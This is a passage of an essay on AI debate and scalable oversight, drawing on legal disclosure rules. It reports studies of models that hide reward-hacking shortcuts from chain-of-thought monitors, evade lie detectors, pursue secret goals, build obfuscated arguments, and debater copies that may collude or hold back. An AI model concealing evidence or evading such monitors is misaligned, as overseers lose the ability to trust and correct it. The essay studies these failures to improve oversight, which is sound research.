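The first row is close to what a prosecutor faces under *Brady*. The usual remedy is a new trial, which puts the prosecution roughly where it would have been had it disclosed the evidence. A party that cared only about winning would therefore conceal the evidence at any detection rate below 100%. Most prosecutors also care about justice and their reputations, but they have little to fear from formal discipline. The magazine Criminal Legal News notes that discipline in the registry's cases fell largely on the police, and rarely if ever on prosecutors. Morton's prosecutor was an exception. He received a ten-day jail sentence and a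 small fine, and lost his licence to practise law.

In AI debate, an enormous penalty would also hurt honest debaters, because checkers make mistakes. If a checker wrongly accuses 2% of honest debaters, an honest debater would lose an average of 9 points per debate under the penalty in the last row of the table. Debaters would then protect themselves by disclosing everything, however trivial, which would make the important results harder to find. Raising the chance of detection avoids this problem as long as the checking is accurate.

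Training also changes the chance of detection, *p*, which the formula treats as fixed, because a model in training tries many ways of concealing things and keeps the ones that work. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied the effect of using a lie detector to help label the answers that a model learns from. According to their summary, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), this reduced deception if the detector caught a high share of lies, if the model learned from a fixed set of answers instead of its own attempts, and if training kept it close to its original behaviour. Otherwise, the model could learn to lie in ways that the detector missed. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, one training method produced deception rates of up to 95% without a constraint keeping the model close to its original behaviour, and as low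 as 25% with one.

According to the table, a 68% detection rate would be more than enough to deter a debater that scored nothing when caught. The experiment suggests that a designer cannot rely on that rate, because it may apply only to the lies the model told before training.

### What a log can record, and who should read it

A lawyer can read a damaging letter and put it back without leaving a trace. An AI debater, however, usually opens files, runs searches and carries out tests through software tools. The system that provides these tools can record each request and its result where the debater cannot alter them. If the debater runs twelve tests, all twelve are in the log, so nobody has to rely on the debater's own count.

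With the log, the debater also does not have to judge what is material. A designer can require the system to release every result, as if a court had ordered the Post Office to hand over the entire error log.

A log of the debater's searches and tests would still miss several things. A model may remember unfavourable studies from its training and never need to search for them. It may do some of its work through other copies of itself, which the designer would also have to log. It may also decide not to run a test that it expects to go badly, like a company that prefers not to know. Stopping early is less harmful than hiding results, at least if the judge sees every test the debater ran. Suppose the judge starts at even odds and each result shifts them by a factor of 1.5. If a debater runs four tests, gets three favourable results and one unfavourable, and stops while it is ahead, the odds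 are 1.5^2, or 2.25 to 1. A judge who ends up 69% confident has drawn the right conclusion from those four tests. The damage comes from choosing tests using information the judge lacks, for example that one laboratory's methods always favour the product.

Someone also has to read the log. In the prosecution of Jeffrey Skilling, the former head of the energy company Enron, the government gave the defence access to several hundred million pages. An appeals court held in 2009 that this satisfied *Brady*, partly because the files were searchable and the government had pointed out important documents. The judge in an AI debate cannot read a log that long, and requiring it would defeat the purpose of the debate. The opposing debater could read it instead, since it reads much faster than a lawyer and has a strong reason to look for whatever hurts the other side.

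This is the best argument for giving the log to the opponent. The opponent could then show the judge the six missing reports, if they fit within the length limit, instead of only warning that some may be missing.

Forced disclosure also has risks. In *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), the Supreme Court protected the notes a lawyer makes while preparing a case, though the other side can still obtain the underlying facts. Justice Jackson worried that lawyers would otherwise work "on wits borrowed from the adversary". An AI debater that received all its opponent's findings might likewise do less searching of its own. It might also search the log for material to use unfairly. An honest debater will probably consider the wrong answer at some point and write a few sentences in its favour before rejecting it, and its opponent could quote those sentences to make them look like an admission.

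Courts have had trouble with drafts too. American experts who testify in civil cases must disclose the facts and data they considered. Until 2010, many courts also made them hand over their drafts and most of their correspondence with the lawyers. Experts and lawyers responded by avoiding written drafts, and some lawyers hired a second expert to consult in private. The rules now protect drafts but still require experts to disclose the facts and data.

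AI debate could make the same distinction by giving the opponent every file, search result and test result, but no drafts or private reasoning. Consultancy has no opponent, so these records would have to go to a separate checker.

### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This "chain of thought" (CoT) can reveal what the tool log cannot, such as a study the model remembers or its reason for not running a test. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, found that a second model could catch cheating on programming tasks far more effectively by reading the reasoning than by looking only at actions and outputs. GPT-4o could monitor reasoning models more capable than itself.

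Penalising a model in training whenever such a monitor finds a trick in its reasoning may teach the model to hide its tricks. Google did something like this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, as measured by how often the model used words associated with them, but the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

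While it was being penalised for what it wrote in its reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts less often but did not take fewer. Features of its solutions that tend to go with shortcuts became 26% more common during the run. If these features are a fair measure, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts at the end as at the beginning. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that penalising the reasoning caused the drop. This was one small run, and the model was not part of any product. Google treats it as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

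The same thing could happen in AI debate without anyone intending it. If the opponent could read a debater's private reasoning and quote it to the judge, the debater would lose points whenever it wrote down a weakness in its own case. It would then learn to stop writing down weaknesses, much as experts stopped writing drafts. Designers should therefore hide this reasoning from the opponent and the judge, at least during training, and show it only to a monitor that has no influence on the reward.

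Even without a direct penalty, a model's written reasoning can be a poor record of how it reached its answer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) compares some written reasoning to a "defense attorney", because it builds a plausible case for a conclusion that the model reached in another way. It describes research in which training made models use hints in the question more often, but their admissions did not increase to match. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which used openly available models, researchers added a penalty for drifting from the original model, and the model learned to cheat while writing as if it were solving the problem. The same kind of constraint made Cundy and Gleave's models more honest. Perhaps it preserves whatever the original model did, which was to give honest answers in Cundy and Gleave's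 study but only to write honest-looking reasoning in the other.

Monitors may also have less to read in the newest models. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade its reasoning monitors when researchers told them to try, though it found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, told the news site Transformer in September 2026 that this kind of monitoring has "no good substitute now".

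### Teaching models to report on themselves

Another approach is to train the model to disclose things itself. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) wrote 385 school-level questions and trained GPT-4.1 to answer each one correctly once and wrongly once. After each answer, a user asked whether it was true, and the model learned to reply honestly.

They then gave the model much longer tasks with a secret second goal. In one, it booked travel for a group of visitors but chose only American Airlines flights, although they cost far more. Its instructions told it to keep the goal confidential. When the researchers questioned it afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret goal. The trained model almost always admitted it, and rarely confessed to a goal it did not have. On a scale where 1 means no missed goals and no false confessions, the score rose from 0 to 0.98.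 Questioning the trained model also recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model.

Questioning worked best when the researchers first asked a multiple-choice question about whether the model had a hidden goal, and only then asked what the goal was. When they began with open questions, the model more often denied having a hidden goal or refused to answer.

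The training made the model more likely to confess but no less likely to pursue the secret goal. It also reduced how often the model followed its operator's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, from 72% to 61%. Li and colleagues point out that this may partly explain the confessions, since confessing meant disobeying an instruction. The goals came from written instructions, and a model might be less able or less willing to report a goal it learned in training.

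In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained models to call a reporting tool during a task whenever the models did something covert, instead of waiting to be questioned. The share of test runs in which GPT-4.1 caused undetected harm fell from 56% to 6%.

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* is less encouraging. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples of truthful and deceptive answers, and asked models whether they had lied. Models did better when they read the conversation as an outsider and judged whether "the AI" had lied than when they were asked about themselves. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, training one family of models to recognise its own lies raised scores from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but scores on new kinds reached only 0.70 to 0.75.

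Hopkins and colleagues also state the main limitation of using a lie detector against selective evidence. It checks only what a model asserts, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. Confessions may miss omissions too. Li and colleagues' model had a secret goal to admit, but a debater's goal of arguing for its side is public, so it may not treat leaving out six test results as something to confess.

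A debater that confessed would also hurt its own chances, so the reward for winning would tend to undo any training to confess. OpenAI researchers tried to prevent this in 2025 by having a model write a confession after its main answer and rewarding the confession only for honesty, as *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes. That paper's own method separates confessing from the main task more completely, by training an honest "personality" in a small add-on that is switched off while the model works and switched on afterwards to report. Training the add-on therefore cannot change how the main model behaves.

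In a debate, the separation would last only if the confession had no effect on the debater's score. A designer could ask the judge for two verdicts, one before reading the confession and one after. The first would set the debater's reward, and people would act on the second. Confessing would then not lower the debater's reward, although the debater would still learn to leave things out of the debate itself.

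Researchers could fairly easily test whether confessions reveal omitted evidence. They could give a debater the twelve test reports, let it argue for the claim, and ask which of the results it had seen would most reduce the judge's confidence. They could then check its answer against the log of reports it had opened. If the confessions proved accurate in this test, researchers would have some reason to trust them about studies the debater remembers from training, which do not appear in any log.

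## What do courts do when only one side is heard?

Disclosure duties usually give evidence to an opponent, who decides how to use it. At an ex parte hearing, no opponent is present to receive it. Courts therefore reverse the usual rule and require the advocate who appears to tell the judge what the absent side would have said. This duty is effective in England, where the absent party soon finds out what the judge heard. It failed badly in the American surveillance of Carter Page, who had no such chance to find out. A single AI system recommending its own work is in much the same position as an advocate at an ex parte hearing.

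### Why the usual rule reverses

Judges hear one side alone when a case is too urgent to wait, or when warning the other side would defeat the purpose of the order. A fraudster who learned that a court was about to freeze his bank account would empty it first.

In an ordinary case, an American lawyer does not have to volunteer facts that hurt the client. The North Carolina State Bar's *98 Formal Ethics Opinion 1* (1998), for instance, allowed a lawyer at a disability benefits hearing to withhold a doctor's unfavourable letter. No lawyer opposes the claimant at these hearings, but the bar did not treat them as ex parte, because the benefits agency has already compiled a written record and the judge can investigate.

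At a true ex parte hearing, where only one side is heard, the judge depends wholly on that side's lawyer for the facts, according to the legal commentary *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings*. Rule 3.3(d) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, a template for states' own rules, therefore requires the lawyer to tell the judge every known material fact needed for an informed decision, "whether or not the facts are adverse".

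The rule covers only what the lawyer knows, so a lawyer who never asked how many tests the client ran does not have to disclose unfavourable results the client never mentioned.

### Full and frank disclosure in England

The leading English case on safeguards for one-sided hearings is the Court of Appeal's *Brink's Mat Ltd. v. Elcombe* (1988). It followed the theft of about £25 million in gold from a Heathrow warehouse in 1983. The security company Brink's Mat traced some of the proceeds to London property deals. In December 1986, it persuaded a judge to freeze the profits from one of the deals without telling the people affected. Stephen Kay, who claimed a share of those profits, said he had not known that the money behind the other deals was stolen.

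Brink's Mat did not tell the judge that Kay had apparently been frank with its investigators about his friendship with the solicitor who ran the deals. His frankness was relevant because a man with something to hide might have been less open.

The judges in the appeal set out what an applicant owes the court:

- The applicant must disclose all the material facts, and the court decides what is material, not the applicant or its lawyers.
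- The duty extends to facts that the applicant would have discovered by making proper inquiries.
- How much inquiry is proper depends on the applicant's case, the harm the order could do to the absent party, and the time available.
- An innocent omission is still a breach, although innocence counts in the applicant's favour.

An applicant must also point out the features of the evidence that most threaten its own case. *Full and frank disclosure means more than just putting relevant matters*, by the law firm RPC, quotes a judge who held that putting a document in the bundle of papers does not satisfy the duty of disclosure. The applicant must disclose "that which, if present, the defendants would have wanted the Court to know".

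If the applicant breaks the duty, the court can cancel the order without considering whether the applicant deserved the order. A milder response, such as a second hearing with all the facts, would deter concealment no better than a new trial deters prosecutors. 3PB Barristers' *Application for a without notice injunction* summarises a later appeal in which the judges said that a strong case is never a good reason for withholding material facts.

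The absent party is also likely to discover any concealment, because it gets a hearing soon afterwards, sees what the applicant told the judge, and often knows better than anyone what was missing.

The court can still be lenient. Brink's Mat kept its order because the omission was innocent and the first judge would have granted the order at once even if he had known the omitted facts. Lord Justice Slade thought cancelling it would be out of all proportion to the mistake. He also suspected that some defendants were alleging non-disclosure on thin grounds because they had no better argument. An AI critic rewarded for finding omissions could learn to do the same.

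*Full and frank disclosure*, by the law firm Farrer & Co, discusses three cases from 2025 as signs that courts are losing patience with disclosure failures. In one of them, Sinclair Pharmaceuticals had obtained an order against two people without notifying them. According to Old Square Chambers' *High Court hands down judgment in the case of Sinclair Pharmaceuticals Limited*, the judge set the order aside because there had been no adequate reason to leave them out of the hearing. Secrecy served no purpose because the company had learned everything it knew about the alleged wrongdoing from one defendant's own solicitors. A designer of AI oversight should likewise first ask whether there is a good reason to rely on one system's candour when a second system could argue the other side.

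### Search warrants and omitted facts

American police also apply for search warrants without the suspect present. In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), detectives had written in their application that two of Jerome Franks's colleagues told them what clothes he usually wore. Franks said the colleagues would deny having spoken to those detectives. The Supreme Court held that a defendant can challenge a warrant after making a substantial preliminary showing that an officer knowingly or recklessly made a false statement that the warrant depended on. The judge then removes the false statement. If the rest of the application does not show probable cause (reasonable grounds for the search), the prosecution cannot use what the police found.

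*Franks* concerned false statements, but lower courts have extended it to omissions. The judge adds the missing facts to the application and asks whether it would still have shown probable cause. In *United States v. Stanert* (1985), an officer seeking to search a suspected drug laboratory mentioned an explosion at the house, but not that it had happened before the suspect bought the house. The appeals court held that the suspect was entitled to a hearing. Other judges have been wary of extending *Franks* too far. In *United States v. Colkley* (1990), another appeals court said that officers cannot be expected to include everything an investigation turns up, and required proof that the officer meant to mislead the judge or was reckless about misleading the judge.

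The *Franks* test is easier on applicants than the English duty. A challenge fails if the omission was merely careless or would not have changed the decision to issue the warrant. Even when a challenge succeeds, the prosecution mostly ends up where it would have been if the officer had been candid, much as it does after a new trial under *Brady*.

### The surveillance of Carter Page

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) lets the American government apply for secret orders to monitor people it suspects of working for a foreign power. The court that grants them has eleven federal judges and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), normally hears only the government's side. FBI policy requires applications to be "full and accurate".

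In 2016 and 2017 the FBI obtained four successive orders against Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. In August 2016 its lawyers thought it was a close call whether they had enough evidence. They decided to go ahead in September, after receiving reports about Page from Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer.

Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's Inspector General, later reviewed the applications. Horowitz (2019), in *DOJ OIG FISA Report*, told a Senate committee that he had found seven significant errors and omissions in the first application and 17 by the last. Two of the omissions stand out:

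- All four applications left out what another government agency had told the FBI about Page. The agency had approved him as a contact from 2008 to 2013, he had told it about his dealings with certain Russian intelligence officers, and one of its employees thought he had been candid. One of those dealings overlapped with a fact that the FBI was using against him.
- In January 2017 the FBI interviewed Steele's main source, whose answers raised serious doubts about Steele's reports. The three later applications did not mention this, although they relied entirely on Steele for the claim that Page was coordinating with Russia over the election.

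The agents had not passed this information to the lawyers who wrote the applications. Horowitz found no evidence that the agents had deliberately misled anyone, but he received no satisfactory explanation for the omissions. He concluded that they had paid too little attention to facts that weakened their case and had not reconsidered it as those facts accumulated. An FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email about Page's relationship with the other agency. Horowitz did not speculate about whether the court would have refused the orders, but the Justice Department later conceded that the last two applications had not established probable cause.

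The agents had a duty of candour and knew that people would scrutinise these applications closely. Unlike an English applicant, however, they did not have to return to court with the other side present. Horowitz pointed out that defendants can challenge ordinary warrants afterwards, but that no FISA order had been challenged in this way.

### Checking what is there

The FBI already had a substitute for an opponent in its Woods Procedures, which since 2001 have required agents to keep a file with a document supporting every factual statement in an application. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) tested this safeguard on 29 applications. The Justice Department eventually reported 209 errors in them to the court. It considered four of these material and said none affected whether there was probable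 cause. In another 209 instances, the supporting document was missing from the file, although the FBI later found support elsewhere.

Many of the errors were trivial, such as wrong dates and misspellings, but one of the material errors was a half-truth. An application included the target's statement of support for an organisation but omitted evidence that he had made it to provoke a reaction from law enforcement.

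The auditors did not look for omitted facts, and the Woods Procedures do not require anyone to. An agent with twelve test reports could file the six favourable ones, cite each accurately and pass the check. Justice Department lawyers did not begin reviewing a sample of applications for completeness until May 2020. These reviews are slow because the lawyers must look beyond the statements in the application.

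Congress has since moved in the same direction. According to notes to the U.S. Code's *Applications for court orders*, amendments from April 2024 require a sworn statement of the facts. They also require procedures for reviewing case files so that applications targeting Americans are accurate and complete.

### What an outside advocate could add

Since 2015 the surveillance court has also been able to appoint an amicus curiae ("friend of the court"), an outside expert who can present arguments the government has not made. This is mainly meant for new or significant legal questions. No amicus took part in the Page applications, where the main problems were factual.

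A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2023) provided for lawyers to scrutinise applications that targeted Americans. According to Celeste for Utah's *56 Key Reforms*, a politician's list of changes proposed in the House, these lawyers would check the evidence for probable cause, identify material weaknesses, and recommend that the court approve the application, refuse it or ask for more information.

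Such a lawyer might have helped Page, but how much would depend on what the lawyer could see. A lawyer who read only the application could not have known what the other agency had said about Page, but could still have asked whether anyone had interviewed Steele's main source. From January 2017, an honest answer to that question would have exposed the problem. A lawyer with access to the FBI's case file would not have had to guess what to ask.

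### Asking an AI adviser for the case against itself

Suppose an AI system writes a program, runs twelve tests on it and advises a manager to release it, mentioning only the six tests that went well. Nobody is there to mention the others. The same problem arises in consultancy, where one model advises a judge without an opponent, and judges are often less accurate than after a debate. The manager could require the system to give the case against its own advice, bring in a second model as a critic, or question the system directly.

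The first option is closest to full and frank disclosure, and the English duty suggests how to word it. A system can easily satisfy a request to "list any limitations" with trivia. It would be better to ask the system what a well-informed opponent would most want the manager to know, and to require the answer next to the recommendation, not in an appendix. The system should also be asked which obvious tests it had not run. Horowitz similarly recommended that the FBI use a request form that prompts agents for information that tends to disprove the allegation.

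There is very little direct evidence that a model asked for counter-evidence will give the strongest it has. In experiments by Giannouris and colleagues, models kept nearly all the adverse facts, which is mildly encouraging, but they moved the favourable ones forward, rather like putting the damaging document at the back of a court bundle. A model can also only report a weakness it has detected. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites earlier research in which models asked to correct their own work did so unreliably without outside feedback.

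A weak counter-case could be worse than none. If the system adds only one of the six unfavourable results, a manager who takes the evidence at face value will be almost as confident in the program as before, and may stop wondering what else is missing because the system seems candid.

Researchers could measure this by asking an adviser for the strongest case against its recommendation, and giving the same files to a fresh copy of the model whose only task is to argue against that recommendation. Separate groups of judges would each read the recommendation with one of the two counter-cases. If the fresh copy's case lowered judges' confidence much more, bringing it closer to what the full files supported, the adviser would be withholding or missing weaknesses in its recommendation.

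Training could also reward candour, but only if someone eventually checks. A designer could recreate the English return hearing by sending a random share of recommendations to a full review, with an opponent and the complete log. If reviewers examined one recommendation in ten and never missed an omission, the penalty for being caught would have to be at least ten times what the omission gained.

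### Adding a critic

A second model can check for problems that the first missed or had an incentive to omit. Like a court-appointed lawyer, it should have access to the log and files, not just the recommendation, and it must be competent in the subject.

Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one model answered multiple-choice questions and a second challenged the answers before accepting or rejecting them. On 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the more capable Sonnet 4.6. Answers that Sonnet never changed and Haiku accepted were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. In two further tests, Sonnet deliberately defended wrong answers, and Haiku accepted only 6% of them in one test and 9% in the other.

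The same pair did much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers and only 25% of its right ones, so its approval didn't help the user identify right answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the hard claims. A stronger critic, Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted 74% of GPT-5.5's right answers and 37% of its wrong ones. In all of these tests the critic was looking for bad answers, so we can infer little about whether it would notice missing evidence.

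### When questioning can verify an answer

The main part of the same paper is a mathematical account of when a person can rely on answers from a single model that may be dishonest. Its example is a conference organiser who asks an AI system for a timetable. The system says that there are no conflicts. Before questioning it, the organiser writes out every requirement the timetable must meet, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. The review then works as follows:

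1. The organiser picks one requirement at random.
2. The system points to the relevant entries.
3. The organiser compares them with the original records.
4. One failure is enough to reject the timetable. After enough passes, the organiser accepts it.

If Lee's keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and her panel starts at 10:15, an organiser who checks that requirement will see the conflict, however cleverly the system answers. If there are 100 requirements and only one has a conflict, checking one at random has a 1% chance of catching it, however the system behaves. Other questions can help the organiser understand the timetable, but they count as evidence only if they too have a known chance of exposing a false claim.

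The same method applies to the twelve tests. Suppose the system claims that all twelve went well, and the manager wants no more than a 5% chance of accepting a false claim. The table assumes that the manager picks a test at random each time, possibly repeating one, and makes no mistakes.

| What is wrong | Chance that one check finds it | Passed checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement in 100 fails | 1% | 299 |
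| One test in twelve went badly | 8% | 35 |
| Six tests in twelve went badly | 50% | 5 |
| Six tests went badly, but the system left them off the list | 0% | No number is enough |

In the second row, the manager would do better to read all twelve reports. Random checks save work only when a false claim would fail many of them, and the manager has to know that in advance. Long reviews also make an honest system's true claims more likely to be rejected, because at each check the system may cite the wrong record or the person may misread it. If each check is free of errors 98% of the time and any error leads to rejection, a true claim passes five checks about 90% of the time but 35 checks only about half the time. Zhang and colleagues have not tested whether people can carry out such checks reliably.

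The last row is the one that matters for selective evidence. Its guarantee depends on a complete list and on records the system cannot change. A tool log could supply both for the tests a system ran itself. For a broader question, such as whether a drug is safe, nobody can list all the relevant evidence beforehand, and a manager who can only ask "Is there anything else?" has to trust the answer.

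## What do courts rely on that an AI debate lacks?

A judge who asks a lawyer "Is there anything else?" has more reason to trust the answer than a manager who asks an AI adviser the same question. The lawyer could lose their licence for lying, and a rival lawyer usually wants to prove the answer wrong. AI debate has only weak versions of these protections, and AI debaters can make arguments too long for anyone to check. The main advantage of AI debate is that designers can take cases with known answers, run each one many times under different rules, and keep the rules that work.

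### Opponents who think alike

Opposing lawyers work for different clients and bring different experience to a case. In AI debate, the same model usually argues both sides. This keeps the sides evenly matched, but both are likely to overlook the same things.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models get the same question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often if they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. More accurate models also make more similar errors, so a rival company's best model may be a less independent opponent than designers hope.

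Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing to see that a particular test result matters. Two debaters would both miss it 1% of the time if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always missed the same results. Deliberate omissions are less of a problem here, because an advocate that hides a result has recognised its importance, and an opposing copy of the same model with the same files probably would too.

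Similarity among judges can also cause problems. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports experiments in which panels of judges discussed a debate before deciding. On panels of similar judges, minorities that started out right abandoned their belief more often than minorities that started out wrong corrected theirs. On more diverse panels, the pattern reversed.

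Copies might also cooperate. A zero-sum reward gives them no reason to, but a model could acquire some other goal in training, and both copies would then share it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers debaters that avoid certain good counterarguments because they do not want people to know about them. If neither copy ever uses such an argument, the judge never hears it and training never rewards it. Two lawyers could also agree to withhold an argument, but each would be betraying a client who might find out.

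To check whether a debater is holding back, Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing it and training its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably was not holding back. They acknowledge that they do not yet know how to rule out holding back entirely.

### What a debater has to lose

If a lawyer disobeys a disclosure order, a judge can fine or jail them for contempt, and a disciplinary body can take away their licence. Prosecutors rarely face either penalty, though Michael Morton's prosecutor received both. The threat works because lawyers have careers beyond the current case, so hiding a document for one client puts their future income at risk.

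An AI debater has no career to protect, and the main penalty a designer can impose is a lower reward in training. Reading about another lawyer's punishment may be enough to deter a lawyer, but this penalty changes a model's behaviour only if someone catches that model omitting evidence.

Training and its penalties also normally end before people start using a model. Buhl and colleagues would therefore continue training during use. Every answer and action from the system would go to debate, and developers would retrain it at regular intervals with the same rewards. This would be stricter than professional discipline, which examines a tiny share of lawyers' work.

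Designers can also reduce a debater's incentive to conceal by not rewarding wins that depended on hiding something, at least when they can tell from a log what it hid. A court, by contrast, cannot stop clients from paying lawyers to win.

### Errors that nobody can find

Cross-examination, completion and disclosure all assume that an opponent can find the misleading part of a case and point to it. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe how this assumption failed in later experiments from the OpenAI project that introduced the questioning of copies. A dishonest debater could build a long argument that had to contain an error, but neither debater could find it. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

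One of their illustrations uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. A slightly simplified version runs as follows:

1. The question is whether the number has any factors other than 1 and itself. The honest debater runs a standard test, which quickly shows that it does but does not reveal them.
2. The dishonest debater answers that it has none. It splits the range where the smaller factor would have to lie into two parts, and states that there is no factor in the lower part and none in the upper part.
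3. One of these statements must be false. The honest debater knows this, but cannot tell which one without an impractical amount of computing.
4. The honest debater guesses. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen part in two, and they repeat the process.

After 20 rounds, the chance that the honest debater has guessed correctly every time is about one in a million. An opponent in the prime-counting debate can always say which half is wrong, but only because the theory gives both sides unlimited computing power.

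Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that finding factors is much harder than running the honest debater's test. They were more worried about ordinary questions. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics problem they had studied. The debater picks a supporting claim that has an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then asserts both the claim and that it implies the answer. If the answer is wrong, one of these assertions is false, but nobody knows which. The debater defends each assertion in the same way, until the error could be in any of a very large number of steps.

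The judge cannot simply distrust long arguments, because honest debaters need them too. Whether or not the argument is sound, one debater says that every step is very probably right and the other says that there is a mistake somewhere. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong and the judge checks 20 at random, the chance of finding the mistake is 2%.

Selective evidence puts the opponent in a similar position for a different reason. Everything the advocate says about the six favourable tests is true, so there is no false claim to find. Barnes and Christiano also met this problem. Their rules made the opponent choose one claim to dispute, which doesn't help when every claim is correct and only the overall impression is wrong. So they added a question to each round about which answer the claims support when taken together. The opponent could use that question to argue that six favourable results prove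 little unless the judge knows how many tests the advocate ran.

### Making doubt enough to win

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that an opponent can win without finding the error. One debater, the prover, argues for an answer, and the other, the estimator, only says how likely the prover's claims are to be true.

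1. The prover gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into smaller claims.
2. The estimator assigns probabilities to these claims.
3. The prover chooses one claim, says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks that claim down further.
4. The process repeats until a person can judge the remaining claim directly.
5. The prover gains points when a later round shows that it was right about the direction of an error, and loses points when it was wrong. Later rounds count for more.

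Suppose the prover falsely claims that RSA-2048 has no factors, and divides the range of possible factors into ten parts. The estimator can reply that exactly one part contains a factor, and that each part has a 10% chance of being the one. This is enough to reject the prover's answer, and the prover can do little about it, because whichever part it picks probably contains no factor, so the estimate was off by only ten percentage points. If the prover divides that part into ten again, the next estimate will be off by about one percentage point.

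Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can always find probabilities good enough to beat a dishonest prover on average. The estimator needs only somewhat more computing power than the prover, as long as each argument has few parts.

The rules are harder on honest provers, because an estimator can also cast a little doubt on many true claims. The theory therefore assumes stability, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the supporting claims cannot greatly change the conclusion. If the probability that each supporting claim is wrong is at most *ε*, the probability that the conclusion is wrong is at most *ρ* × *ε*, where *ρ* is a small number.

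The paper's example of a stable argument is a majority of studies. If eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, two of those eight would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear, which gives a *ρ* of 4. If the estimator assigns 5% doubt to each study, confidence in the conclusion falls by at most 20%. A proof that needs all twelve of its steps has a *ρ* of 12, so the same doubt about each step could lower confidence by 60%.

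When no stable argument exists, the procedure rejects the prover's answer even if it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this makes the procedure less useful but no less safe, since dishonest provers still lose on average. They suggest that computers could check precise mathematical proofs separately. Their theorem concerns rewards across many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about any one of them. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version's main theorem.

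Training also has to produce the behavior that good incentives reward. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained provers and estimators on questions about long passages. Instead of learning to reason truthfully, the models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative habits. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the behavior training finds. However, their debaters started from a model with only one billion parameters, which sometimes failed to give a valid probability before training, so the result is weak evidence about much larger models.

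A stable argument can still be selective. For example, eight of the twelve studies on the prover's list may support the drug, while another twelve studies are missing. The estimator could give a low probability to the claim that the list is complete without naming a missing study. The prover would then have to defend the claim, but this would help only if someone could eventually check whether the list is complete.

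### Debaters who out-argue people

Lawyers are more practised at arguing than jurors, but an AI debater may be more persuasive than anyone its judge has met. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters, even when the human experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

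Most of the AI system's advantage seems to have come from producing a lot of information quickly. Coached experts could match the system when it was limited to human writing speed and message length. This matters for selective evidence because an advocate with more true facts available can choose a more persuasive set. The result also supports strict length limits, even though they hinder an honest opponent too.

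In these experiments nobody argued the other side, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. Two equally persuasive debaters might cancel each other out, unless one uses a trick the other does not. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested such tricks in 68 AI-written debates about detective stories. Both debaters had the whole story and had to keep to its facts. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known human bias, for example by adding jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others.

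Each of the 369 participants read one debate. The rewriting moved their verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The design probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges and left the other side's arguments unchanged. An opponent who could respond might have pointed out the fallacies.

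Judges also need a certain level of skill to benefit from hearing an opponent. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) reported that debate beat consultancy only when the judge's ability was above a threshold.

### Rules with other purposes

Courts have to find the truth, but they also have to protect defendants, keep some conversations private, limit costs and bring disputes to an end. Legal rules have developed over centuries to serve all of these aims, so their long history doesn't necessarily mean that they are good at finding the truth.

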